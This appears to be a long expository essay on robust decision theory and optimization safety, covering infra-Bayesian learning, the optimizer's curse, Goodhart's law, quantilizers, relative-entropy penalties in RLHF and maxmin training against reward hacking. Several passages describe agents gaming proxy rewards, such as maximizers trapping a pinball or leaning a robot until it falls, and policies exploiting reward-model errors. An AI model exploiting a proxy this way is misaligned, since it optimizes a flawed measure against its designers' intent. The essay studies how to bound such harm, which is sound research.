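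Several hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose it is true both that action A always has an expected reward of at least 0.3 and that action B always has an expected reward of at least 0.6. An agent with low regret under both hypotheses will earn an average of about 0.6 or more in the long run, because the more favorable guarantee also applies. The agent therefore benefits from any regularity it can learn, even if a more pessimistic hypothesis is also true.

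Researchers who study hostile environments usually compare the agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid this comparison because in some robust Markov decision processes, regret against that policy must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Their agent only has to match what a true hypothesis guarantees.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm repeatedly estimates how the environment will respond and chooses actions that either earn a good reward or help distinguish between hypotheses. It makes these estimates with a method modeled on a prediction market. Averaging past outcomes would be unsafe, because nature can change its behavior and leave the agent too optimistic round after round.

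One of their results covers *tabular* learning, in which the states and actions are few enough to list in a table. Let *S* be the number of states, *A* the number of actions, *H* the number of steps in an episode and *T* the number of episodes. If we leave out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds on total regret are:

- **Earlier bound:** *H*² × (*SAT*²)^(1/3)
- **Appel and Kosoy's bound:** *H* × (*S*³*AT*)^(1/2)

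The earlier bound grows with *T*^(2/3) and the new one with *T*^(1/2). After a million 10-step episodes with 10 states and 5 actions, the formulas give an average regret per episode of about 3.7 for the earlier bound and 0.7 for the new one.

The new bound depends more heavily on the number of states, so it is better only when *T* exceeds *S*⁷*A*/*H*⁶. This takes 50 episodes in the example but would take about 500 million with 100 states, so the improvement mainly matters for very long periods of learning.

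The algorithm is also not computationally efficient. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any algorithm can achieve regret proportional to *T*^(1/2) in this setting in polynomial time. An efficient algorithm exists for a related game if the agent can see its opponent's moves, but Appel and Kosoy consider that assumption unnatural for their purposes. The inefficiency matters because infra-Bayesianism is meant for agents with too little computing power to model their world. The theorem shows that such an agent could receive enough information to learn, but not that it could do the necessary calculations.

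Appel and Kosoy still go beyond the 1993 rule and the 2005 models by asking how quickly an agent can discover which constraints its environment obeys. Gilboa and Schmeidler explain how to update a given set of beliefs, and Iyengar, Nilim and El Ghaoui explain how to plan with a given uncertainty set. Appel and Kosoy were not the first to study this question, since the earlier tabular bound comes from research on games between several learners, but their theory is much more general.

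### The trap bandit

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes the first working infra-Bayesian agent and compares it with Bayesian agents on simple problems called *bandits*, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and receives a random reward.

In one problem, the first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It does so even if the first arm gives more reward for a long time, because an adversary could be making that arm look attractive. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would choose the same arm, so the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage in this test is only over Bayesian agents with less suitable priors.

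The trap bandit allows some learning. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a safe world, that is the only unknown. In a risky world, the better-paying arm is a trap that occasionally costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm pays more, but none to whether the world is risky. It chooses the arm with the higher worst-case value.

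The Bayesian agent in the following table is *greedy*, meaning it always picks the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret here is the gap between the agent's expected reward and that of someone who knows the true world.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for a risky world | 0.04 | 9.6 |
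| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for a risky world | 0.65 | 610 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for a risky world | 0.015 | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior. The advantage disappeared when the Bayesian agent had a correct prior. A Bayesian agent that used *Thompson sampling* with the wrong prior also did badly, with a catastrophe rate of 0.645 and a median regret of 595. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true.

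The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a trap that has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss on each pull. In a risky world, each pull of the trapped arm then gives 9.6 less expected reward than a pull of the other arm. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret equals the regret from one such pull, while the median regret of the greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior equals the regret from about 63. The greedy Bayesian assigns a probability close to 1 to the world being safe, and it gets little evidence against this until the trap causes a loss.

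In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 means it picked the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It avoided the arm that might be a trap, so it never collected evidence that could have shown that arm to be safe. Its caution resembles that of the owner in Savage's example who replaces a ladder whatever the test shows.

The prior had to be very wrong for the Bayesian agent to start out incautious. If an agent knows which arm gives more reward, that arm has the higher expected reward as long as the probability of a risky world is below 4 percent. The misspecified prior put that probability at 1 percent. With a prior of 5 percent, a Bayesian agent would have started out cautious too, even though 99 percent of worlds were risky.

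The infra-Bayesian agent does not need this number, but its designers have to decide whether to give it one. Kosoy and Appel's framework allows an ordinary prior over safe and risky worlds, and with such a prior the agent in this experiment would have behaved like the Bayesian one. Its loss of 39.6 instead of 0.4 in mostly safe worlds comes from treating the risk as something nobody can assign a probability to.

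## How search by a capable system magnifies small errors

In the trap bandit, the world was risky or safe at random, so an agent could reasonably neglect a risk that was rare enough. Rarity protects much less when a system compares many options and keeps the highest-scoring one. If one option in a million is harmful and also scores higher than all the others, a system that compares all million will choose it.

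| Options drawn at random | Chance that the highest-scoring one is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

Harmful options are equally rare in every row, but a longer search is more likely to find one, which it then keeps because harmful options score higher. If they scored no better than the rest, the chosen option would be harmful only one time in a million, however many options the system drew.

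Garrabrant makes this argument in *Optimization Amplifies* with draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single draw exceeds 4 about 0.003 percent of the time, but the largest of a million draws almost always does.

Strong search can also produce opposite results from two nearly identical objectives that give similar results under weak search. In another of Garrabrant's examples, someone draws random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. The number kept is in the upper half about 51 percent of the time with 10 draws and 93 percent with 1,000. With 10,000 draws, it is almost always close to 1. If the objective is distance from 0.501 instead, the number kept from 10,000 draws is almost always close to 0.

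Garrabrant concludes that people who build strong optimizers need to care about the difference between 99.99 percent and 100 percent, which scientists can usually ignore. Garrabrant asks for the kind of understanding that engineers have of steam engines, rather than certainty that an AI system is safe, which would be an impossibly high standard.

### The optimizer's curse

Search also inflates estimates when none of the options is harmful. Suppose someone estimates the values of several equally good options, each with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero, and chooses the option with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is too high by the following amounts.

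| Options compared | Average overestimate, in standard deviations of error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | about 2.0 |
| 1,000 | about 3.2 |

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof that also covers options of unequal value. The winner has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's and a true value no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

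The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, but the reduction is smaller than first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) considers three options whose true values are spaced one standard deviation of the estimation error apart. The average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 given in the original article. The decision-maker still picks the best option 73 percent of the time.

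The choice itself may therefore be good. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by a statistician who had studied the same problem independently, stresses that the mistake is in the estimate of how well the choice will turn out. *Valuing Winners* (2026) similarly finds that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to choose well or to know what the chosen option is worth.

*The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* explains Smith and Winkler's remedy, which is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior. For example, suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and errors also have a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule then halves every estimate. The next table compares this corrected estimate for the winner with the winner's average true value. It also shows what happens if the errors are actually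 twice as large as the analyst believes.

| Options compared | Corrected estimate, error size right | True value | Corrected estimate, error size wrong | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.72 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.62 | 1.45 |

The correction removes the overestimate for any number of options if the analyst uses the right error model. If the model is wrong, the remaining overestimate grows from about 1.0 to 2.2 as the analyst compares more options.

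The correction can also change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose option A has an estimate of 2 with an error of 0.5, and option B has an estimate of 3 with an error of 2. With the same prior, the corrected values are 1.6 for A and 0.6 for B.

Several readers of the post asked where the prior should come from. Ben-Haim describes an alternative that needs no prior. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option whose estimate can be off by the most and still meet that minimum, with the error measured in units of that option's usual error. If the minimum is 1, A can tolerate an error of two units and B an error of one, so this rule also picks A. If the minimum is 2.5, only B's estimate is high enough, so the rule picks B.

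Demski once claimed that Bayes' rule solves the problem, but withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) because the rule prevents disappointment only if the prior is right. Someone with a wrong prior can see one estimate after another turn out too high and still not correct for it. Demski thinks it would help more to compare past estimates with results and adjust new estimates accordingly. This works poorly for extreme values, because people have seen few of them.

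*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much selection inflates test scores when language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a fixed set of test questions. By the end of the runs, these scores exceeded accuracy on 600 other questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

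For versions the program accepted in the first round, a statistical model with a prior from separate runs predicted the average error well. With 16 questions, it predicted that measured gains would be 9.0 points too high on average, and the actual figure was 9.1. Predictions for individual tasks were off by several points, and the model no longer applied once the program had reused its questions. Over whole runs, rules that corrected for noise did no better than accepting every apparent improvement. Testing the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

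### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. AI researchers call it *Goodhart's law* when a proxy stops tracking a goal as someone optimizes the proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

In the *regressional* case, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for error. A coach who chooses players only by height will get a team that plays worse than one would expect from the usual link between height and skill. This is the optimizer's curse again, which statisticians have long studied as regression to the mean.

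In the *extremal* case, the search goes outside the range in which people observed the proxy working. For example, a wind gauge may read too low above its design limit, which changes the link between measured wind and damage. Statisticians call this problem out-of-sample prediction, and robust control covers it if engineers can bound the model's error at the extremes. Ordinary checks can miss the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model is accurate on randomly assigned treatments and passes a check on separate data. The treatment that looks best under the model still achieves nothing, because it is at the end of the range, where the model fails.

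In the *causal* case, acting on the proxy breaks its link with the goal. People carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying one does not bring rain. A builder may use a correct model of wind speeds to place windmills, then find that the windmills have changed the wind. Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in the 1970s that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Theories of causal inference deal with it more generally.

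In the *adversarial* case, another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. This is a problem in game theory and contract theory. Carroll's principal faces a version of it when the agent has ways to produce output that the principal doesn't know about.

Each mechanism therefore has an older theory. Demski and Garrabrant add that, as optimization becomes stronger, they expect regressional problems to appear first, then causal, extremal and adversarial ones. If so, success against the early problems is weak evidence of success against the later ones. Adversarial problems are especially hard to observe in advance, because a weak search may not produce an adversary.

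### When selection helps and when it does harm

The damage from regressional error depends on the *tails* of the distributions, which describe how common very large values are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. They ask what happens to the goal when someone keeps only the small fraction of options that score highest on the proxy.

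Suppose the error in an option's proxy score is independent of how well the option meets the goal. An option that meets the goal poorly can match the proxy score of a better option only if its error is larger. How often this happens depends on how much less likely the larger error is.

- With normally distributed errors, each extra unit of error is harder to get than the one before. A high goal is therefore a growing advantage, and stricter selection keeps raising the average goal.
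- With exponentially distributed errors, each extra unit reduces the probability by the same factor. The advantage of a high goal stops growing. If the goal lies between 0 and 1, its average levels off and further selection is useless.
- With errors that follow a *power law*, very large errors are much more common, and an error of 101 is almost as likely as one of 100. If the goal lies between 0 and 1, it soon makes almost no difference to which option wins. The average goal first rises, then falls back to the average of options chosen at random.

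A thick tail can also help. If the goal value and the proxy's error both follow power laws and the goal value has the thicker tail, the options with the highest proxy scores mostly have very high goal values too, so the proxy works extremely well at the top of its range.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selectively a proxy can be used when its errors are thick-tailed. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, keeping fewer than about half the options may already be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is about 14 percent. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

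The results can be worse if the error depends on the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which the goal cannot fall below zero and large errors are most common when the goal is near zero. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal value falls toward zero. It falls faster if the error has a thinner tail, because a given large error is then even more strongly associated with a low goal value. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, dependence between them does not cause this reversal as long as the goal varies more than the error.

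In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst example, the goal has no lower limit. The proxy's error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thickest for the worst options. As selection on the proxy becomes stricter, the average goal value of the selected options falls without limit. A developer could therefore do unlimited harm by optimizing a proxy they know to be unbiased and usually accurate for good and bad options alike.

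Another simulation modeled a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how strongly past content shapes users' preferences. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with users' actual satisfaction. The best version achieved an actual satisfaction of about 56,500. The version that scored highest on the designers' measure scored about 61,100 on it but achieved an actual satisfaction of only 986.

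### Why more search cannot break a complete bound

These failures all concern averages, correlations or frequencies, whereas a worst-case bound applies to every option. If every option in a set causes a loss of at most 50, a system that picks from the set causes a loss of at most 50, however it picks. In the example at the start, suppose the harmful option causes a loss of 50 and the others cause none.

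| Options drawn at random | Expected loss | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 50 |
| 1 million | 31.6 | 50 |
| 10 million | 49.998 | 50 |

The average loss over all the options, 0.00005, is a very poor predictor of the loss from a strong search. The worst-case bound is far too pessimistic for a single random draw but nearly exact for ten million draws. Search by a capable system therefore brings the loss closer to the worst-case bound but cannot push it past the bound.

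Search can make a rare option likely only if that option exists. A reader of Garrabrant's post made a similar point about its opening puzzle, which concerns numbers that contain only the digits 0 and 1 in several bases. The number 82,000 has this property in bases 2 to 5. A rough probability argument suggests that no number above 1 has it in bases 2 to 6, but Garrabrant knew of no proof. The reader objected that this example supports the opposite conclusion, because if no such number exists, even a superintelligence cannot find one.

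The same reasoning shows which proxies survive unlimited optimization. Suppose a proxy is never wrong by more than *c* for any option:

1. The winner's goal is at least its proxy minus *c*.
2. The winner's proxy is at least as high as the proxy of the truly best option.
3. The truly best option's proxy is at least its goal minus *c*.

If no error is larger than *c* in size, the option the system chooses scores at most 2*c* below the best possible on the goal, however many options it compares. This limit doesn't apply to El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, because their errors have a fixed variance but no maximum size.

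A limit on the options can also magnify small errors. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a model in which a proxy omits some of the things people value. In this model, maximizing the proxy pushes everything it omits to the lowest possible level. In one example, people value happiness and beauty equally, limited resources force a trade-off between them, and the proxy counts only happiness.

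| Situation | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Proxy maximized, beauty can fall to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Proxy maximized, beauty cannot fall below 3 | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| True value maximized | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

Neth points out that such a lower limit can prevent the harm. With a limit of 3, even perfect optimization of a bad proxy leaves people better off than before.

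The uncertainty set must contain everything the search can bring about, and a set of priors may not do so even when it covers every state. In the payoff table used to introduce maxmin, a limit of 0.05 on the probability of state 3 does not constrain a system that can choose the state. The bound over the three states still holds because it already includes the payoff of −100.

Bounds that assume a limited search need the same care. Yudkowsky's password calculation, for example, does not cover an attacker who can make more than a trillion guesses.

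### Arguments that no guarantee survives

If a proxy is always within *c* of the true value, choosing the plan it ranks highest loses at most 2*c* compared with the best plan. This guarantee requires a limit on the error for every possible plan, including plans unlike anything people have considered. Demski suspects that a model of people's values justifies only limited optimization unless it is perfectly accurate. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a proxy with bounded error is a counterexample, but it is right for models that are accurate only on average or in familiar cases.

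Demski also argues that assigning probabilities to several accounts of what people value does not solve the problem. Suppose three accounts are equally likely. Plan A scores 10, 10 and −10 under them, while plan B scores 3 under each. Plan A has the higher average, 3.3, even though it is terrible if the third account is correct. A wider search can find more plans that score badly under one account and well under the others. Under maxmin, the system would choose B, and searching more plans could raise the lowest score of its chosen plan but never reduce it. This protects people if the correct account is in the set.

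Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can neither specify exactly what they want nor train a system that exactly satisfies the specification. Since nobody can predict when further optimization will start to do harm, the paper concludes that developers need to limit optimization. This follows if developers know nothing about the size of the errors. If they could prove a maximum error, they would know the most harm optimization could do and would not need to find the point where harm begins.

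In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a theorem about an agent that maximizes a proxy reward. The designer's true reward for each outcome lies between −1 and 1. The designer gives the agent the proxy, and the agent, which knows its environment, chooses the policy that maximizes it. The proxy is *consequentialist*, meaning it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent achieved them.

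Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a threshold. They place this threshold between two baselines:

- The higher baseline is the best that a policy can do without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there.
- The lower baseline is what happens when a highly capable agent maximizes an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes. The agent may rearrange the world into something people would not recognize.

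Marklund and colleagues give conditions under which almost any proxy leads a capable agent to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Simple or random behavior is safe under the same conditions. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone cause a serious failure. They conclude that, with a fixed objective of this kind, designers can avoid catastrophe only by limiting the agent's capabilities, and that the right limit also produces valuable results.

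The theorem is a powerful argument against trusting a system just because most of its possible policies are harmless. It does not violate any worst-case bound, because the true reward in the model can never fall below −1, however capable the agent is. The agent usually does not come close to the worst case, since Marklund and colleagues expect an agent that deliberately minimized the true reward to do much worse than one with an unrelated objective.

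But that bound is useless to the designer, because a reward of −1 is the worst outcome possible in the model. A bound over all the agent's policies holds no matter how the agent searches, but it helps only if the worst policy is tolerable. If one of the policies would cause a catastrophe, the designer has to change what the agent can do or how it chooses.

Taking away the agent's access to the grid's controls removes some catastrophic policies from the set it can choose from, so a better search cannot bring them back. Making the agent search less thoroughly, or choose partly at random, leaves those policies in the set but makes them less likely to be chosen. The designer then needs a bound on that likelihood that holds for whatever method the agent uses to choose.

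## Worst-case bounds that survive a strong optimizer

Designers can limit how likely an agent is to choose a harmful action by tying its choices to a distribution of actions they already trust. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed one such method in 2016 and called an agent that uses it a *quantilizer*.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution* of actions, such as the actions people would take on the same task. It ranks these actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and draws one of those at random, in proportion to its base probability. If the base distribution is human actions, the quantilizer imitates people when *q* is 1 and approaches the highest-scoring action people might take as *q* approaches 0.

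The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. The kept actions have a total base probability of *q*, so drawing only from them divides each one's probability by *q*. All other actions get probability 0.
2. No action therefore becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution.
3. Take any cost that is never negative. The expected cost is the sum of each action's cost times its probability. No term grows more than 1/*q*-fold, so the sum doesn't either.

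The proof makes no assumption about the proxy, so it holds however wrong the proxy is. It also holds however capable the agent is, because more computing power can improve the ranking but cannot raise the limit of 1/*q*.

Nature can choose the costs after seeing the quantilizer's probabilities, but must do so before the quantilizer draws an action. Suppose there are a million equally likely actions with an average cost of 1, and *q* is 0.01. The expected cost is then at most 100. If nature could choose the costs after the draw, it could put the total cost of a million on the chosen action.

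Suppose that people who perform a task cause serious harm once in a million actions. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 then has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it with each action. This is a strong guarantee for a single action, but over 10,000 actions the expected number of harmful ones can be as high as 1. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action can reach 63 percent, compared with 1 percent for people.

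The bound is weaker when harm requires several actions. If it requires two particular actions, and people take each of them once in 10,000 times, they take both about once in 100 million times. The quantilizer can take each one once in 100 times and both once in 10,000, so the harm can become 1/*q*² times as likely, instead of 1/*q* times. MIRI's *New paper*, which summarizes Taylor's results, acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

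A designer can instead rank complete plans of 10,000 actions and draw from the top 1 percent of plans. Any harm then becomes at most 100 times as likely, however many steps it takes. But people already had a 1 percent chance of causing harm over a whole plan, so the limit on that chance is 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. The benefit also shrinks if the scores of single actions are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Quantilizing each action then raises the average score per action by 2.67, while quantilizing whole plans raises it by 0.027.

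No method gets a higher expected proxy score than a quantilizer under the same limit on expected harm. The limit is 1/*q* times the expected harm under the base distribution, and it must hold however harm is spread across actions. Because all the harm could come from a single action, a method that meets the limit cannot make any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base distribution. A quantilizer maximizes the expected proxy score within this constraint by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as it allows.

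Financial analysts already used the same set of distributions. The *conditional value at risk* of an investment is its average loss in the worst fraction *q* of cases. This equals the highest expected loss that nature can cause by making cases up to 1/*q* times as likely. For example, if an investment loses 100 in 1 percent of cases and nothing otherwise, and *q* is 0.05, nature can raise the chance of a loss to 20 percent, so the conditional value at risk is 20.

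A quantilizer picks from this same set the distribution with the highest proxy score. Its expected cost therefore cannot exceed the conditional value at risk of the cost, which can be much lower than the simple bound. If half of people's actions cost 1 and the rest cost nothing, the simple bound at *q* = 0.01 is 50, but the conditional value at risk is only 1.

Quantilizers also address the objection that an agent accepting any good enough action might build a maximizer to do its work. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will avoid this if building a maximizer is unusual in the base distribution. If people would hand a task to an unrestricted maximizer once in 10,000 times, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would do so at most once in 100, which may still be too often.

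### When quantilizing gives the best guarantee

The bound covers hidden harms but not hidden benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the proxy score and a hidden part the designer left out. The designer supplies demonstrations and assumes the hidden part averages at least −*k* across them. For example, a designer may forget to tell a robot not to break vases, but people who demonstrate the task will rarely break any. Carey then looks for the strategy whose worst-case performance is best, considering every hidden part that fits this assumption.

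| Limits on the hidden part | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | Quantilize | Quantilizer's average proxy score − *k*/*q* |
| Never below −*c*, no upper limit | Maximize the proxy or imitate, whichever guarantees more | Highest proxy score − *c*, or demonstrators' average proxy score − *k* |
| No limit in either direction | Imitate | Demonstrators' average proxy score − *k* |

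If hidden benefits have no upper limit, nature can give an enormous one to an action the quantilizer never takes. This raises the demonstrators' average, which lets nature add large hidden costs to the actions the quantilizer does take. An imitator gets the benefit along with the costs. Even small hidden benefits weaken the guarantee. If each action can have a hidden benefit of up to *b*, the guarantee falls by *b*(1 − *q*)/*q*, which is 99*b* when *q* is 0.01.

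The best *q* depends on how quickly proxy scores rise among the top actions. Suppose the hidden part is never positive, *k* is 0.01, and the demonstrators' proxy scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| *q* | Average proxy score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.02 | 2.42 | 0.5 | 1.92 |
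| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is highest when *q* is between 0.02 and 0.03. Below that, the possible hidden cost grows faster than the proxy score.

Maximizing the proxy plus an imitation bonus does not give the same protection. An agent that does this usually settles on one action, and in the worst case all of the hidden cost falls on that action. The more actions there are, and the rarer each one is, the larger this cost can be.

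Carey tested quantilizers on three video games and simulations, using recordings of human players:

- **Mountain Car.** A car must climb out of a valley as fast as possible. The proxy rewards being far to the right, so a maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished.
- **Hopper.** A one-legged robot should stay upright and move forward. The proxy rewards leaning forward, so a maximizer leaned until it fell over.
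- **Video Pinball.** The proxy is the game's score. The true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, which a maximizer did.

Quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the maximizer in all three tasks. In Hopper, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did much better than imitation, but in the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was Video Pinball, where theory favored quantilizers because the hidden part of the reward could never be positive. This may be partly because the agents learned from a limited number of recordings and only approximated a true quantilizer.

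### Relative-entropy penalties

Developers of language models usually limit optimization with a relative-entropy penalty instead. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to score highly on it. They subtract the penalty from the score, using the original model as the default policy. This is the same penalty that Ortega and Lee interpreted as a game against an imaginary adversary.

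A quantilizer limits how much more likely any action can become than it was under the base distribution, whereas relative entropy averages the logarithm of that increase over the actions the policy takes. The difference is large for rare actions. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a relative entropy of at most 4.6 nats from its base distribution, and takes an action with a base probability of one in a million at most 0.01 percent of the time. Another policy with a relative entropy of 4.6 nats could take that action 38 percent of the time.

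Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether the penalty protects true value when the reward model makes errors. The answer depends largely on whether the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of very large errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as it does under a power law.

The theorem applies when the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed and have a finite average. For any target average reward, however high, and any positive limit on relative entropy, some policy then reaches the target within the limit. The proof constructs such a policy by making rewards above some high threshold slightly more likely. In the following example, a reward exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*², and each policy raises the average reward by 100.

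| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, original model | Chance of exceeding it, new policy | Relative entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.5% | 0.061 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 0.005% | 0.0008 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 0.00005% | 0.00001 |

As the threshold rises, the policy needs to exceed it less often to gain the same average reward, so the relative entropy approaches zero. The relative entropy does not approach zero when the tails are thinner. If rewards followed an exponential distribution with an average of 1, any policy that raised the average by 100 would have a relative entropy of at least 95 nats.

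If true value is light-tailed, a policy with almost no relative entropy from the original model has almost the same average true value as that model. Nearly all of its extra reward comes from errors. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, although the policy in the theorem gains almost no true value and need not do harm.

In the power-law example, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could not raise the average reward above 20, the average of the top 1 percent. But a limit on reward does not ensure a gain in true value. As *q* shrinks, a quantilizer selects more strictly on the proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that under strict selection, the average true value can fall back to where it started if the errors have thick enough tails.

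Thin-tailed errors avoid this if they are independent of true value, but may not if they depend on it. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 when true value lies between −1 and 1, and are zero otherwise. Almost all of the very highest-scoring outputs then have a true value between −1 and 1, however strict the selection.

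### What the theorem leaves open about training

The theorem proves that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. A policy with high reward and almost no relative entropy is only one of many that score well on the penalized objective. Kwa and colleagues think reward and relative entropy would more likely both keep growing during training, in which case true value might grow too.

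They are more worried about developers who adjust the penalty to hold relative entropy near a fixed target. A policy could then raise its reward by making rare exploits more extreme, while using less of the allowed relative entropy to improve ordinary answers. Developers can prevent this by capping the reward, but a cap can introduce other errors. For instance, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

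Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Rewards from the first were approximately normally distributed over 30,000 random strings of text. Rewards from the second were approximately normal over 16,000 texts written by a language model, but the results on random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for unusually high-scoring texts and found little to exploit. A policy that produced the highest-scoring of these texts 1 percent of the time would have a relative entropy of about 13.4 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

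These results suggest that the errors were light-tailed, but samples of this size cannot rule out rarer extremes. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that true performance eventually falls as RLHF moves a model further from its starting point. Independent, light-tailed errors would not cause this decline, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that large errors tend to occur in answers that are bad in other ways. They conclude that relative-entropy penalties alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

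### Maxmin training over correlated rewards

Another approach includes the proxy's possible errors in the training objective. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts from a *reference policy* that the designer trusts and assumes that the proxy has correlation *r* with the true reward on the actions this policy takes. The uncertainty set contains every reward function with that correlation and a fixed average and variance. The agent maximizes its expected reward under the worst member of the set.

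To find the worst reward for a given policy, Liu and colleagues rescale the proxy and all possible true rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The solution uses two numbers:

- *p* is the policy's average proxy reward.
- *χ*² measures how far the policy departs from the reference policy. It is the average of (*L* − 1)² under the reference policy, where *L* is how many times as often the new policy takes an action in a given state.

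Each possible true reward is *r* times the proxy plus a part that is uncorrelated with it. Nature controls only the uncorrelated part, and makes it lowest where the policy goes more often than its proxy reward would explain. The worst-case reward is

*rp* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*χ*² − *p*²).

For example, suppose the reference policy chooses equally among 100 actions, the proxy is 1 for half of them and −1 for the rest, and *r* is 0.4. A policy that chooses equally among the 50 actions with proxy 1 has *p* = 1 and *χ*² = 1, so its average true reward is at least 0.4. A policy that always takes the same one of those 50 actions also has *p* = 1, but its *χ*² is 99 and its worst-case true reward is about −8.7, because the proxy's error can be concentrated on that action.

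This is a standard kind of problem in robust optimization. Nature's role resembles that of the opponent in H-infinity control, whose disturbances are penalized according to their energy. Here the fixed variance limits nature, so it cannot make the reward terrible everywhere. In the usual robust Markov decision process, by contrast, nature chooses the worst case separately for each state.
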